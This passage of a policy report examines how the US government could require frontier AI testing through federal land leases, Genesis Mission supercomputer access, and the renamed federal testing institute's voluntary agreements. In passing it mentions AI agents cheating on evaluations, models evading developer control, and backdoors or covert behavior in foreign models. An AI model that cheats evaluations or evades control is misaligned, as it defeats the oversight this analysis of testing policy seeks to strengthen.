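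OpenAI has had a voluntary testing agreement with the institute since 2024, so in this case the gap might have made little practical difference. It would matter more if OpenAI withdrew from the agreement, or if the customer were a developer that had never signed one. No AI developer has been publicly linked to the Paducah or Savannah River data centers, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the gap would matter there.

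#### Passing the condition to the customer

The department could require a landlord to include the testing term in every customer contract. Federal agreements often use such requirements, called flow-down clauses. One of the possible clauses for Oak Ridge, on kickbacks, would have required the tenant to include most of the clause's terms in its subcontracts.

However, that clause defines a subcontract as an agreement to obtain supplies, materials, equipment or services. It would cover the company that sells SB Energy its cooling pumps but not the one that rents the finished data center from SB Energy. A testing clause would have to cover customers explicitly and specify whether it applied only to those that develop models or also to firms that rent a few servers to run other developers' models.

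The department may have a simpler tool in the power to approve subleases. Oak Ridge tenants would have needed the department's written approval to sublet, and it could have refused "for any justifiable reason". With a similar term in the Ohio lease, officials could have withheld approval for OpenAI to use the federal land until OpenAI, which controls the models, signed its own testing agreement with the institute.

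This would work best when a customer takes a whole building, as OpenAI plans to. A customer that buys computing power by the hour may not be a subtenant, just as a hotel guest normally is not. Many AI developers rent capacity this way, so a landlord and its customer could avoid the approval rule by calling their contract a service agreement. To prevent this, the lease would need to cover any arrangement that gives a developer a large share of the site's computing power, whatever the parties call it.

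#### Who bears the penalty

Even a well-written testing clause is awkward for the department to enforce. If an AI developer refuses a test, the department's main threat is to end the lease, which would hurt the developer's landlord and its lenders more directly than the developer. Paducah's investors plan to spend more than $100 billion and would hardly accept a term under which they could lose the site over a customer's dispute with the government about a model.

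A narrower penalty would be easier to negotiate. The lease could require the landlord to stop offering new capacity to a developer that refused testing, or let the government charge the landlord, which would then recover the money from the developer. Either penalty would fall on the developer and keep the buildings in use. A more direct solution would be to require the developer to sign a separate agreement with the institute, with its own penalties, before moving in.

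#### When the customer arrives late or leaves

The department has the most bargaining power while builders are still competing for land, but a builder may not yet know who will use the data center. In Ohio, OpenAI's lease came five months after the campus was announced. In its Oak Ridge request, the department asked applicants who would use the data center, for how long, and what they would do if a major user left. Officials could therefore have learned an AI developer's name early in some cases. Where no customer had signed, they could only have written a condition that would apply to a later one.

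A testing term that applied to every major user of the Ohio site would also cover any company that replaced OpenAI, as long as the landlord had agreed to the term at the start. An agreement with OpenAI alone would not bind its successor, and AI companies rise and fall in much less time than a long lease lasts. The financing already allows for a change of tenant. Nvidia supplies the chips and has guaranteed up to $105 billion in connection with the lease. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia could take over the lease or help find another customer.

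A condition limited to the federal site would still miss the models that OpenAI runs in the first two Ohio buildings if those stand on private land, as the permit record indicates. OpenAI could use the same power lines, chips and staff across the whole campus and keep a model outside the condition by running it in a building on private land. To prevent this, the department would have to make the condition cover the entire campus in exchange for the federal land.

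## Energy Department supercomputers and research agreements with AI companies

The Energy Department also shares its own supercomputers and scientific data with AI companies. A testing condition would be easier to enforce there than in a lease. An AI developer would use the department's machines directly rather than through a landlord, so officials could close its account without ending anyone's lease. However, the published access conditions cover who may use the machines and how users must protect data, and none requires a company to let the government evaluate a model.

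### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department leads it under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

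The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal datasets, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. Researchers might, for example, train a model on decades of federal materials data, use an agent to pick out promising compounds, and have a robotic laboratory make and measure them.

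Two groups are developing most of the platform, according to the Department of Energy's March slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The American Science Cloud connects the computers and data, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium writes software that many research teams can reuse. The program had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the federal commitments announced in July at more than $5 billion.

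### What the companies agreed to

In December 2025 the department announced that 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding for the mission. The list in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* includes

- the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- the chip companies AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and NVIDIA;
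- cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Oracle.

The department does not appear to have published the memorandums, so announcements are the main evidence of what the companies promised. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for further work on AI and advanced computing. According to EnergyNow (2025), OpenAI would deploy frontier models in the laboratories' research environments, while Anthropic would supply its Claude models and a dedicated team of engineers to build agents and other tools for the laboratories.

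These are services to the department. The announcements do not mention evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, although an unpublished memorandum could contain such a term. An agreement to explore opportunities creates few duties, and a company would be unlikely to breach it by refusing a test. The department did state one technical expectation, that products made for the mission be "architecture-agnostic". This protects the government as a customer, because the products should not depend on one company's chips.

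In February 2026 the department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings companies, universities and laboratories together in working groups. By July it had more than 340 members, including 157 companies. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to it. NVIDIA committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

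Officials have less to bargain with in the consortium than they had with land, because the companies are the ones providing something valuable. In return, the companies' tools reach thousands of scientists who may become paying customers, and the companies can join federally funded projects. Large teams applying for a $293 million round of research funding had to include a private partner. The department could have required those partners to have a testing agreement, much as the AI Action Plan proposed tying research grants to DNA screening.

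### Who pays for the machines and who uses them

In late October 2025, a month before Trump signed the Genesis order, the department announced several new supercomputers. AMD would supply the chips for Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and NVIDIA and Oracle would help build Equinox and Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Discovery is an ordinary government purchase, but the department is using a new kind of partnership for the others, in which companies share the investment and the computing power.

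| Machine | Who pays | Who owns it | How the computing time is divided | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | The department and AMD, in undisclosed shares | Not disclosed; the laboratory runs it for the department | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users, including AMD | Running by November 2026 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | The department, through competitive procurement | Probably the government | No private share announced | Due in 2028 |
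| Equinox, Argonne | The department and its partners, in undisclosed shares | Not disclosed | Shared, but no split published | In early development in July 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | The department and its partners, in undisclosed shares | Not disclosed | Shared, but no split published | In early development in July 2026; no delivery date |

Accounts of who pays differ. Tom's Hardware, citing a Reuters report, wrote that Oak Ridge would host both of its machines and the companies would pay for the hardware and software. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes "co-investments" by both sides in Lux and a traditional procurement for Discovery. It puts the total for the two machines at more than $1 billion in public and private money. For *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*, Zhang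 (2025) asked the laboratories how much each side was contributing, but their spokespeople gave no further details.

#### Lux

Lux is the only one of the four with a published division of computing time. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the machine, measures time in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a server with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and the facility reserves the other half for paying users. AMD uses some of the reserved time for development and testing and can offer some to new public or private partners.

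AMD therefore appears to pay for its computing time as well as invest in the machine. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, understood that AMD would buy time on Lux at roughly the laboratory's cost, which fits the facility's description. The return on AMD's investment is less clear. It may be a stake in the hardware, a guaranteed share of the time, or mainly a prominent place to demonstrate its chips.

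The department had planned to deploy Lux in early 2026, but the machine first appeared in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, on November 16, in 14th place. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that Lux was live. The department had promised that the new kind of partnership would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Lux took a little over a year from announcement to operation, still much faster than the schedule for Discovery.

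#### Equinox and Solstice

The Argonne machines are further behind. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) said construction of Equinox, with 10,000 GPUs, would begin immediately. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) said it would be delivered in the first half of 2026. But in June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages", and in July the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* described them as in early development.

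Solstice would have 100,000 GPUs, about 25 times as many as Lux. The department tied the project to the July 2025 data center order and expects researchers to train "new frontier models" on the two machines for open science. NVIDIA says Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases", so companies evidently expect to use some of it themselves. If their share is large, an AI developer could train a commercial frontier model on a machine at a national laboratory.

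#### What a company could train on Lux

Lux is too small for most frontier training but large enough for some models that worried the Biden administration. A paying user must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each GPU can perform up to 5 × 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in AI training, so the minimum purchase allows

8 GPUs × 5 × 10^15 operations per second × 3,600 seconds × 175,000 node-hours ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

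That is a quarter of the 10^26-operation threshold at which the 2023 AI order required companies to report on a model. The reserved half of Lux could exceed that threshold in a year at full speed. Training runs often achieve less than half of full speed, so a company would need nearly all of the reserved time to reach the threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. At full speed, a user would reach it in about 700 node-hours, or 0.4 percent of the minimum purchase. At a third of full speed, it would take about 1 percent. Biotechnology is one of the fields that the Genesis order singles out, so someone may well train a biological model of this size on Lux.

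### Conditions on access

Section 5(c) of the Genesis order contains most of the conditions for outside partners. It requires the Energy Secretary to ensure that partnerships "preserve the security of Federal research assets and maximize public benefit". The secretary must also write detailed rules on the form of the agreements, intellectual property, data and cybersecurity, and the vetting of users.

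The order requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators". Vetting can keep out a foreign agent or someone with a false identity, but it shows little about what a trusted researcher's model can do. The department was also slow to settle the details. According to its March slides, an expert group was still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting four months after Trump signed the order.

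The order requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes and cybersecurity standards" for outside collaborators who use datasets, models and computers. This provision lists models alongside data as things to protect. Lux uses the department's "Moderate" security controls, the same level as Frontier, Oak Ridge's flagship supercomputer. At this level, a company may bring export-controlled software and data onto the machine. The facility plans a stricter level that would also allow private health information and military technology covered by arms-trafficking rules.

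The same clause requires measures to ensure compliance with "classification, privacy, and export-control requirements". Export controls, which restrict who may receive certain technology, are security conditions, like the rules on vetting and cybersecurity. They resemble the January 2025 order's rules on protecting sites and model weights more than its testing clause.

The secretary must set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what partners invent under the mission. The slides mention plans to draft standard wording for "lightweight agreements" between companies and laboratories. Trade-secret protections could make testing harder. For example, a confidentiality term might prevent a laboratory scientist from telling the testing institute that a partner's unreleased model was unusually good at finding software flaws.

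The order also calls for "model-sharing agreements", which would suit a testing condition because they have to settle who may use a model and for what purposes. The department could insist that those purposes include evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities and passing the results to the institute. It has not announced that any agreement includes such a condition.

#### Evaluation under the mission

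Section 6 of the order, "Evaluation and Reporting", concerns the program's progress. Every year the Energy Secretary must send the President a report on subjects such as the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships with companies and "measurable scientific advances". The report does not have to cover the models' risks.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium comes closer to model testing. The department's slides show separate teams for "Model Evaluation", "Safety and Security" and "AI Self Improvement". The Argonne facility describes "rigorous evaluation and safety tools" that should help make AI workflows "reproducible, trustworthy, and scalable". This suggests that the tools mainly check whether scientists can rely on a model, such as whether a fusion model correctly predicts plasma behavior. Laboratories could use some of the same tools to look for dangerous capabilities, but a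 company that brings its own model to Lux has no published obligation to let anyone use the tools on it.

### Whether the conditions replace the testing clause

A company could meet every published condition for using Lux without anyone checking whether its model can help design a more dangerous virus. Suppose a biotechnology startup buys the minimum amount of time on Lux and trains a model on viral genomes, hoping to design vaccines. The department vets the startup's employees and protects its data, the agreement settles who owns the results, and the startup complies with export controls. Six months later, the startup takes the finished weights away and sells access to the model.

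The testing institute could have asked to evaluate the vaccine model under the memorandum clause in the January 2025 order only if the startup had owned or operated a frontier AI data center on a leased federal site. The clause would not have covered users of a laboratory-run supercomputer. To cover them, Biden's officials would have had to write a similar term into the agreements for using Lux.

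The Genesis conditions therefore protect federal data and equipment from the people who use them, whereas the testing clause was meant to find out whether models could harm people outside the site. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight of dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. Its commentary cites biotechnology as a field where dual-use problems arise routinely.

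The department could still add a testing condition for paying users, which would avoid some of the problems with leases. In many cases, the agreement would be with the developer itself. The facility already controls accounts and schedules jobs, so it could withhold computing time until a user had arranged an evaluation. Paid projects can last up to five years, so an agreement signed in December 2026 could run until late 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. As with a lease, new officials could stop asking for tests.

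Such a condition would probably apply to few frontier developers, because companies like OpenAI have far larger data centers and would lose little by not using Lux. It would matter more to startups and research groups, because the facility sells time on thousands of GPUs without a long commitment. According to the facility, no other system does this. Some of those users train specialized biological models that a rule aimed at the largest general models could miss. Solstice would give the department more bargaining power, but only if the agreements with NVIDIA and Oracle let the department set terms for commercial users.

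### What the government can learn as a partner

The mission gives the government another way to learn about AI models. A supporter of these partnerships could argue that officials learn more from them than they would have from a testing clause. The January 2025 order did not specify how often or how thoroughly models would be tested, and an evaluator with a few weeks and a fixed set of questions can miss abilities that appear only when an expert works with a model for months.

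The national laboratories employ nuclear physicists, chemists and biologists who can tell a useful answer from one that only sounds plausible. If Anthropic's engineers build agents alongside them, these scientists will see how the models handle real research problems, where they fail and how quickly they improve. A laboratory can also observe how much computing power a project uses on the laboratory's own machines. The 24 memorandums cover several leading AI developers, whether or not those companies ever want federal land.

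This argument works well for general knowledge of AI but less well for dangerous capabilities. Scientists who use a model to design better batteries have no reason to ask it for help with a nerve agent, and the commercial version would probably refuse if they did. It is unclear whether the partnerships give them a version without safeguards, and nobody has announced that laboratory staff must report worrying behavior.

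The Energy Department's partnerships with AI companies also give it reasons to avoid bad news about their models. It has promised large gains in scientific productivity and depends on the companies for models, engineers and computing credits. An official who found a serious danger in a partner's model might have to interrupt hundreds of research projects and embarrass a company that had donated $200 million. The official might still report the danger, but would have more to lose than an evaluator whose only job was testing.

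The department's history gives some support to this concern. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The commission knew reactors well, but critics argued that its interest in the industry's growth made it too lenient. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

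The comparison is imperfect because the testing institute is not a regulator and also relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The government could separate the two roles and still learn from being a partner. Laboratory scientists could suggest which abilities to examine and help judge the answers, while people outside the Genesis Mission ran the tests and reported the results. The department already has nuclear weapons specialists who can do this kind of work, including classified tests of whether models reveal dangerous nuclear information.

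## The federal testing institute under three names

Under the memorandum clause in the January 2025 infrastructure order, tenants on federal land would have signed an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026. It is still part of NIST and still offers companies voluntary testing, but it has a small budget and no permanent director, and some of its officials now answer to the White House.

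### The two renamings

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first name change on June 3, 2025. According to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center would continue to evaluate AI systems' capabilities and risks, develop best practices and link government and industry. Lutnick was more hostile to the institute's past in his own statement, complaining that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

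Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had welcomed Biden's infrastructure order, focused more on what Lutnick had kept. In a statement reported in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group described the change as the same core mission under a new name and credited bipartisan support. Lutnick did not need Congress to approve the change, because the Commerce Department had set up the institute itself and no statute fixed its name or duties.

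The second change followed an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in websites, letters, reports and other non-statutory documents. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies the new term to everything that federal law already defines as AI. The institute can therefore evaluate the same systems as before, including ordinary ones. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days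 to draft a legal definition.

CAISI probably became CAISSI within two weeks of the order, though the exact date is unclear. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that predates the new term, was last edited on September 30, 2026, and a Reuters report used the center's new name on October 12. Officials put innovation ahead of standards in the new name, rather than simply replacing "AI" with "SI" to get "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

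### What the mission statements cover

AISI set out its mission in a strategy document in May 2024, and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, gave it specific testing tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states the current mission. The wording is almost identical to that of the mission Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the table treats the two missions as one.

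| Subject | AISI, until June 2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
| Relations with developers | Voluntary agreements, with testing before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations |
| Risks named | National security, public safety and individual rights; NSM-25 listed cyber, biological and chemical threats | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
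| Models that act on their own | NSM-25 called for tests of autonomous malicious behavior and of automated work on other dangerous models | Not named for American models; "covert, malicious behavior" appears only in connection with adversaries' systems |
| Foreign models | Security implications of significant public models, under the January 2025 order | Their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and possible backdoors |
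| International work | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and seeking US dominance of standards |

The part of the institute's mission that matters most for a testing clause changed little. Biden's clause would have had tenants "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations", and the current mission is to "facilitate testing and collaborative research". Both list cyber, biological and chemical risks. An official with a memorandum signed in January 2025 could use it to request a test of a model's hacking skills without exceeding the center's current mandate.

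The mission no longer includes individual rights, or public safety as a category separate from national security. The word "safety" does not appear in CAISSI's mission statement. The change started before the renaming. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias".

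The missing reference to autonomous models may matter more in practice. A model that evades its developer's control could cause serious harm without helping anyone build a weapon. The words "such as" allow the center to test for this, but a developer could object that the risk was not "demonstrable". That objection has become harder to make since companies and governments began reporting real incidents.

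The center's staff evidently work on these problems anyway. They have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST's news listings include a recent CAISSI document on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

Mission statements also don't show which goals officials put first. NIST (2026), a set of slides from March, lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing could contribute to most of these, especially secure deployment, but none is about finding out whether an American model is dangerous, which was the main purpose of Biden's clause.

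### Money, staff and directors

The center receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget and one-twentieth of what OpenAI pledged in AI tools and credits to the Genesis Mission in October. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary and overhead, far less than AI companies pay experienced researchers, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power or outside experts.

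With three or four large campuses on federal land and several models at each, 40 people could not have thoroughly tested everything Biden's clause covered, especially if they also had to evaluate Chinese models and write guidelines.

The center has partly made up for its size by working with others. It has done joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute and signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data and models without seeing them directly. It also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, to support AI evaluations for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to commercial models.

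The MOU on USAi comes closer to a testing condition than anything in the published lease terms. If a company had to let CAISI evaluate its model before agencies could use it on the platform, it would be accepting testing in return for government business. However, the MOU is between two agencies and does not itself bind companies, and evaluations for buyers may focus more on a model's reliability than on its ability to help build weapons.

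Staffing has been unstable since the change of administration. AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST might dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who have less job protection because they are new to their posts. AISI was especially exposed because it had recently hired most of its staff. NIST made much smaller cuts that spring, but the threat still gave people with good offers from AI companies a reason to leave.

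In April 2026 a new director took over and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November, according to Euronews (2026) in *US centre for AI safety left leaderless*.

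An acting director can do the job, but one who also runs all of NIST has less time for it. Voluntary testing depends heavily on trust. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model wants to know who will see it and whether that person will still be there when the results come in.

### The interagency group and the classified tests

The institute was always meant to share the testing with others. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The other members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share experts and equipment, develop tests together and carry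 out joint red-teaming exercises.

The taskforce gave the institute access to specialists who could judge whether a model's answers about weapons or pathogens would work. CAISSI's mission statement does not name the taskforce, but it still directs the center to develop and carry out evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, and adds the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to that list.

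The center's current mission limits it to leading unclassified evaluations. This excludes most serious testing for nuclear risks, because evaluators often need secret information to judge a model's answers. For example, to tell whether a model's proposed change to a warhead design would help, an evaluator has to know how real warheads work, and the correct answer may itself be classified.

The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in a classified setting in 2024, before Biden signed NSM-25, and the work continued under Trump. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as those about a student's homework. In early tests it sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly.

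These tests do not depend on the institute, so they could continue if the Commerce Department closed it. They are also unconnected to the memorandum clause, which named only AISI. But the national-security clause in Biden's order named no agency, so the Energy Department could have used it to have NNSA test a model developed on a federal site even if the institute no longer existed.

### The halt in public reports

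In its last months under Biden, AISI published two reports with its British counterpart on pre-release tests of American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports described what the evaluators had tried and how well each model had done.

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had started asking in August why it no longer released reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The halt probably began in the summer. CAISI had not stopped completely before June 16, because it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that day. It had also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April.

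The center has continued to publish some material since the Associated Press story. On November 24, about two weeks after the story, it released a draft guide that is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone with a task. To measure it, evaluators might ask one group of novices to plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help and another to do it with only an internet search, then compare the results. The draft is guidance for others on how to run such a test, rather than a public report on how a particular model did.

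The center has some good reasons to keep results private. A detailed report on how evaluators got around a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same, and companies may give the government better access if they do not have to worry about bad publicity. Neither reason requires the center to withhold everything. It could publish the names of the models it tested, what it tested them for and a short conclusion, while leaving out the methods.

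Nobody outside the government can tell whether the center is testing American models regularly. Biden's clause would not have solved this, because it did not require the institute to publish anything. Even if a tenant had signed the MOU, the public would have had no way to know whether any test followed.

### Direction from the White House

The Commerce Department's center, CAISI, had no part in the main AI testing policy of 2026. The White House's June testing order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigned the Treasury Department, NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the order does not mention CAISI. NSA and CISA had belonged to the taskforce that the institute chaired.

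CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers shortly before the order came out. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials had the center take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain why the center was absent from the order, and the White House said only that many agencies were contributing to its AI plans. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne who worked in the Obama administration, said people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined".

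The center may be missing from the order simply because the order deals mostly with cyberattacks. NSA knows more about those than NIST does and can run classified tests. But the center's own mission includes cybersecurity, and the AI Action Plan had recommended in 2025 that it lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks. An administration that still wanted it to lead would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

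In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center around April, when its director changed.

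The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two anonymous former officials who said people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts agree on the general direction of the change but differ on how formal it is. Neither describes a legal transfer of the center, which NIST still lists as its own.

Critics worry that the White House could change or soften findings to please AI companies, or politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do this work. The worry is harder to dismiss because the center has stopped publishing reports. If it published its findings, scientists could compare them with their own tests and notice important omissions.

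The administration defends the change by saying that closer direction would improve coordination, and a White House official mentioned coordination problems to The Information. This is plausible, because by the fall the center, NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the Energy Department all had some part in testing models or planning tests, and a company could reasonably have asked which of them to call. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Kratsios was one of the three officials who signed the AI Action Plan, so he has at least publicly supported giving the center an important role in testing.

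The center's independence was also limited before October. It is part of an executive department, its director serves without a fixed term, and the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. Its protection came mostly from NIST's long reputation for careful measurement and presidents' usual practice of leaving the institute's technical findings alone. White House officials could coordinate testing without ending that practice, by deciding which agency tests which risk and leaving the scientists who run each test in control of what their report says about it.

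### What a clause naming "the Director of AISI" would mean today

If the Energy Department had signed a lease in January 2025 with the clause from Biden's memorandum, the tenant probably could not refuse a Commerce official's request to test its latest model now by arguing that AISI no longer exists. The other party to the MOU would have been the Secretary of Commerce, whose office has not changed, and Lutnick publicly presented CAISI as the same institute with a new name. NIST also shows CAISI's mission statement at the web address it once used for AISI.

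The tenant's obligations would also continue without a permanent director. Federal law limits how long an acting official can fill a post that requires Senate confirmation, but the director's post doesn't require it, so an acting director could normally sign an MOU or request a test.

A tenant could more easily challenge a request from Kratsios or Cairncross, because the clause gave the right to cooperation to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the institute's director. The tenant could insist that the request come from the Secretary or the director. Lutnick could fix this with a letter, but the tenant might still worry about where the results would go. The White House also makes AI policy, and its officials could use a bad result against the company in an unrelated dispute.

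The clause was also broader than the center's current mission. It covered national-security "or other significant risks", so the Secretary could in theory request a test for discrimination or for loss of human control over a model. The MOU would allow such tests, but the center has no instruction to look for discrimination and no specific instruction to test American models for loss of control.

The tenant would therefore still have its duty, and a government office could invoke it for at least a few models. As before, testing would happen only if officials asked for it, and they might now need approval from Kratsios and Cairncross.

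Better drafting could have prevented some of these problems. A clause that named the institute "or any successor the Secretary designates" would have prevented arguments about the name. The clause could also have let an Energy Department laboratory or an approved private evaluator take over if a later secretary closed the institute. The tenant could have paid for the tests, so that they did not depend on the institute's budget. If the lease had required an evaluation before each major release, the tenant would have had to arrange one even if the government did not ask.

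## Voluntary testing agreements and the 2026 order on frontier models

By May 2026, five AI developers had agreed to let the testing institute evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. None of the agreements depends on where a company builds its data centers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking skills, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

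### The 2024 agreements under Trump

The institute, then called AISI, announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. Each company signed an MOU that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing model risks. The institute intended to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

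Neither MOU depended on the 2023 AI order's reporting duty or on the use of federal land, so both survived Trump's two revocations. The companies or the institute could still have withdrawn, but testing continued. It did so even though, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the institute had been expected to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that institute staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within a business day.

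In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had renegotiated them to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The government therefore did not have to restart testing with these two companies from scratch. Neither version of the MOUs appears to be public, so it is unclear when they were renegotiated or which terms changed. Lutnick's instructions and the plan both concentrate on national security, so the new MOUs probably cover other harms less.

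### What access the institute gets

On May 5, 2026, the institute announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do related research with the developer. The announcement gives no minimum testing period and does not require a company to act on the results or wait for them before releasing a model. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

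Developers "frequently" give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, which does not identify the companies or models involved. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who stole its weights or got around its safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Because the institute's mission limits it to leading unclassified evaluations, other agencies probably run the classified tests using access the institute negotiated. Many of these agencies belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group from 2024, which was still giving the institute regular feedback in May 2026.

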